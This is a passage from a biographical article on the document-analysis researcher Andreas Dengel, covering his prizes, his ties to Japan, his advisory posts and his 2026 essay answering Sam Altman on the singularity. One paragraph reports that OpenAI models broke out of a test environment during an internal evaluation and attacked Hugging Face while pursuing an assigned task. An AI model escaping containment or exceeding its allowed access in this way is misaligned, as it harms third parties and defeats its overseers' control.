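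Dengel has also brought the state government in as a partner. Rhineland-Palatinate's digital ministry, under the minister Dörte Schall, signed a cooperation agreement with DFKI to develop AI software for the state administration and demonstrate it in practice. The agreement, which DFKI announced, initially runs for three years. It sets the legal terms for future project contracts, so the ministry and DFKI still have to agree on each piece of software separately. Dengel said that the partners would document what they learned so that others could understand and reproduce it. The documentation could be the most useful part for other public offices, which handle much the same forms and letters.

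## Honours, advisory posts and public statements on AI

### Prizes from document analysis

Dengel's first major prize from his own field was the ICDAR Young Investigator Award, which IAPR introduced in Ulm in 1997. He shared it with J.J. Hull while serving as the conference's programme chair. The field was small, and many of the strongest candidates probably had some job at the meeting, so the overlap is less awkward than it looks. In 2004 IAPR elected him a fellow "for contributions to document understanding and for service to IAPR".

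His most important prize in the field is the ICDAR Outstanding Achievement Award, which he received in Sydney in September 2019. The conference has given it every two years since 1999 for basic research, student training and industrial work. DFKI's *Andreas Dengel receives highest award in the field of document analysis* (2019) attributes the award to his leadership of the document analysis community, his "innovative socio-economic solutions" and his contribution to "semantic reading systems", which work out what a text means as well as which characters it contains. The phrase "socio-economic solutions" is vague but probably refers to his companies, since the release also mentions Insiders and b4value.net.

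DFKI calls the award the field's highest, which seems fair. Jürgen Schürmann, Dengel's co-host in Ulm, was the first of the ten earlier winners. The others include George Nagy, whose page-cutting trees Dengel had built on, Henry Baird, who founded the DAS workshops with Dengel, and Horst Bunke, who won in 2009. These were the people best able to judge Dengel's work, but they were also long-standing colleagues, so the award is better evidence of his standing in the field than of how well his programs read letters.

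### Osaka and the Order of the Rising Sun

Dengel's ties to Japan grew out of a 15-month visit to DFKI by Koichi Kise, a Japanese document researcher, around 2000. In 2008 the two founded the Institute on Document Analysis and Knowledge Science at Osaka Prefecture University. A year later the university made Dengel a *kyakuin*, or honorary professor, with the right to teach and examine students. By his own account, he was the first non-Japanese person to hold that post there. In 2018 he also became a "Distinguished Honorary Professor", a title that only five researchers had received in 135 years, according to DFKI. The university merged with Osaka City University in 2022 to form Osaka Metropolitan University, where he is now a professor.

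Students have also moved between the two cities. According to Osaka Prefecture University's *The Fruits of Academic Exchange!* (2021), 18 students from Osaka had studied in Kaiserslautern by late 2021, and two of them had earned German doctorates. Eighteen is not many for an exchange that had lasted more than 20 years. One of the 18, Shoya Ishimaru, earned his doctorate while working at DFKI and became a junior professor in Kaiserslautern in 2021.

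In November 2021 the Japanese government awarded Dengel the Order of the Rising Sun, Gold Rays with Neck Ribbon, the third of the order's six classes. The Japanese embassy's *Ordensverleihung an ausländische Staatsangehörige im Herbst 2021* (2021) gives the official reason as his contribution to scientific exchange and mutual understanding between Japan and Germany, while the headline of DFKI's *Japan honors Prof. Andreas Dengel with high-ranking order* (2021) presents the award as an honour for "services in artificial intelligence". Japan honoured 124 foreigners that autumn, and the other two Germans on the embassy's list were a former mayor of Lüneburg and a retired museum curator from Berlin.

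The embassy also listed him as chairman of the Flexible Factory Partner Alliance, a non-profit organisation founded in Japan. Dengel has chaired it since 2017. Factories use more and more wireless devices, which can interfere with one another, and the alliance promotes a common standard for controlling them.

DFKI has since set up its own laboratory in Japan, with Kise as the link. Dengel said the laboratory should deepen existing partnerships and "establish the DFKI brand even more strongly in Japan", idw reported.

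### German honours and the 2019 jury

In 1997, Dengel won the research prize for technical communication from the Alcatel/SEL foundation, which DFKI calls one of the most prestigious personal science awards in Germany. In 2021 he became a member of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, which advises politicians and the public on technology. Rhineland-Palatinate gave him its order of merit in 2022. A few months earlier, the state's science minister, Clemens Hoch, had thanked him for his services to the state as a place for science. DFKI gives no reason for the order, but it was probably for much the same thing.

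Another honour on his DFKI profile appears to be a mistake. According to the profile, a jury commissioned by the federal research ministry selected him in 2019 as one of the most influential scientists in 50 years of German AI, for his research in document analysis, but the jury's list of influential scientists does not include him. DFKI made nearly the same claim in its release about the Japanese order.

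The jury worked for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society, in a project that the ministry funded. According to the society's *#KI50 Project* (2019), 18 experts met in Berlin in May 2019 and deliberated for almost seven hours. They chose ten researchers from more than 80 nominees and, in a separate category, ten technologies. The Fraunhofer ICT Group lists the researchers as Elisabeth André, Wolfgang Bibel, Susanne Biundo-Stephan, Gerhard Brewka, Otthein Herzog, Bernhard Nebel, Bernhard Schölkopf, Jörg Siekmann, Wolfgang Wahlster and Stefan Wrobel. Dengel is not on the list, though he may have been among the other 70 or so nominees.

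In *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019), DFKI celebrated the selection of ten formative figures in German AI research and correctly named the five who had worked at DFKI. Dengel was not one of those five.

The claim probably comes from the list of technologies. DFKI wrote in its notice about the Sydney award that autumn that the ministry had voted document analysis one of the ten most significant technologies in German AI history. The jury, not the ministry, made the choice, but the rest is plausible. ML2R (2019), a German machine learning centre, confirms another entry on the list, the data-mining software RapidMiner. The evidence for document analysis is DFKI's own notice. If the jury did choose it, Dengel deserves a good share of the credit, and someone later turned an honour for the technology into a personal one.

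The German version of his profile also places him among the top three scientists in document analysis worldwide. DFKI doesn't cite a ranking for this claim, and the English version omits the claim.

### Advising the state and other bodies

In September 2020 Malu Dreyer, then premier of Rhineland-Palatinate, presented an AI agenda for the state. It would double the state's investment in AI to 36 million euros over the following years, according to RPTU's *Prof. Dr. Anita Schöbel is Rhineland-Palatinate's first AI Pilot*. As part of the agenda, the state appointed two AI ambassadors, Dengel and Katharina Zweig, a Kaiserslautern computer scientist who studies the effects of algorithms on society. DFKI dates his appointment to that September, but the state government dated it to the end of 2020 in a written answer to a member of the state parliament, published as the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's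 *KI-Agenda in Rheinland-Pfalz* (2022). The state may have announced the names in September and made the formal appointments later.

In its answer, the government reported only that the ambassadors had started work, so it is not clear what they do. The agenda also created the more clearly defined post of "AI pilot". The first pilot, the mathematician Anita Schöbel, is a contact for researchers and companies interested in AI and mobility. An ambassador's job is presumably broader and more public, explaining AI to people and speaking up for the state's research. It doesn't seem to be central to the agenda. In *Aktueller Stand und Forschung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz in Rheinland-Pfalz*, the state's digital minister, Schweitzer (2023), described the agenda's professorships, research groups and university alliance for a parliamentary committee but did not mention the ambassadors.

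The post also means that Dengel promotes a policy that can benefit his own institute. DFKI is one of the institutions taking part in the agenda, and in early 2023 the state's science ministry separately gave DFKI's Kaiserslautern site 760,000 euros for computing equipment. A small state would have trouble finding a well-known AI researcher without such ties.

In 2009 Dengel advised the federal government in a working group on making information technology more consumer-friendly. He belongs to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a national network of AI experts. In 2021 he joined Rhineland-Palatinate's biotechnology advisory board and the executive board of the International Neurodegenerative Disorders Research Center. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper on whether AI could help find drugs for Alzheimer's disease.

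He has also reviewed work for public research funders in Germany, Norway, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. Reviewers help decide which projects receive money, so this role probably has more effect than an ambassador's title, though it gets less attention.

### His answer to Sam Altman

Dengel's fullest recent statement on AI is a reply to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had popularised the term in a 2005 book. In Kurzweil's version, machine intelligence overtakes humanity and technological progress becomes impossible to predict. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045.

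Altman means something less abrupt. In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he argued that the change would come gradually, as people got used to each new ability of AI, so life could still look normal, with people in control, after the singularity had begun. His main evidence is the speed of progress. Ten years ago he and his colleagues talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it, and now he is thinking about what comes after it. He also expects the result to be hugely positive. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out a weakness in the gradual version, which is that any new ability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

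In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Dengel defined the singularity more strictly, as the point at which AI improves itself so quickly that it essentially writes its own programs and people can no longer follow. He considers this "a long-term possibility, not an imminent reality". The two men therefore disagree less than it first appears. Dengel accepts that AI is already changing knowledge work radically, and even that it is more intelligent than people in many respects, or soon will be, but he objects that it doesn't yet build better AI on its own.

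He also questioned Altman's motives. OpenAI was planning to go public, and talk of a singularity attracts investors and makes the company's technology seem more important.

Dengel has interests of his own. DFKI has industrial shareholders and depends on project money, and one of its sponsors is Google, a competitor of OpenAI. In the same piece he argued that AI will need explicit representations of social norms and knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of connections. His department has worked on storing knowledge in this way for about two decades, so it would be well placed to win funding if others agreed. But DFKI is a non-profit company with no share price to raise, and it too benefits when people are excited about AI, so his warning against hype went partly against his own institute's interest. Neither man's motives can settle whether AI has begun to improve itself.

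### Do people still drive innovation?

Dengel wrote that people "remain the innovation engine". He said that they develop better AI systems, which then help them create the next generation of systems, and that this pattern has not changed.

The word "unchanged" is hard to defend, because Dengel noted in his own essay that AI already writes software and supports research. AI laboratories need both to build their next models. Even if people still choose the direction, AI now does part of the work that only people used to do. Dengel gave no figures for how the work is divided, so it is hard to check his view that an AI that independently builds more powerful AI is "still far" off.

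In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about this and other recent advances. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He said the models were trying to complete a task that people had given them, not pursuing goals of their own. He added that they could not sustain themselves and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

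Jackson's reading supports Dengel's view of who sets the goals more than his view of who has the ideas, because the models pursued their task in a way the researchers had not anticipated. The incident doesn't settle the question, though, because breaking out of a test environment is a different skill from designing a better AI system.

Dengel attributed AI's remaining limits to missing abilities, including continuous learning and causal thinking, rather than to a lack of computing power. Continuous learning would let a model retain a correction as a clerk does, for example that one supplier always puts its invoice number at the bottom of the page. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training can use the correction later only if other software stores it and supplies it again. Dengel proposed no test for any of these abilities, so it is hard to say how far away they are.

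### Leaving decisions to people

Most of Dengel's essay would matter even if Altman were right about the singularity. Dengel argued that AI systems can discuss ethics but don't experience the consequences of their actions and cannot bear responsibility for them. A system built for efficiency may make excellent decisions within its own task and still harm society, because efficiency, fairness, legality and sustainability often conflict.

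A farming program that maximises the harvest, for example, might recommend a lot of fertiliser, some of which pollutes the groundwater. Dengel would rather have the program show how much extra wheat the fertiliser would bring, how much pollution it would cause and how uncertain both estimates are. The farmer would then decide, within limits set by an elected government. Dengel accepts that decisions take longer when people with different interests argue about them, because he thinks these arguments protect societies from making collective mistakes.

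A program can influence a decision through the options it presents. If it leaves out the effect on groundwater, the farmer may never consider that effect. An AI agent may also take thousands of small steps in a day, and a person who has to approve each one will soon stop reading them. Asking a person only about doubtful cases, as smartFIX did, would reduce the load. It would not help when a program assigns high confidence to its decisions but has the wrong goal, which is the case that worries Dengel.

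He also wants regulation to secure transparency and human control, and wrote that the EU AI Act had been creating clear rules "since August 2026". Some of the rules applied earlier. The Act came into force in August 2024, its first bans applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which include the Act's main requirements for human oversight. Dengel may therefore have overstated what began that August.

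### Has his view changed?

Dengel's basic message has stayed much the same since at least October 2021, when Table.Media profiled him under the headline "do not overestimate artificial intelligence". That was more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later, when the federal government chose Kaiserslautern for one of its MISSION KI centres, he said he wanted a discussion with all parts of society to build trust in AI, according to idw.

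By 2026 he was giving the same warning about much more capable systems. He wrote that AI was already writing software, analysing data and helping to develop drugs, and that it was faster and more productive than people in many tasks. He did not predict how this would affect the number of jobs. He still expected people to choose the goals, even where AI did more of the work.
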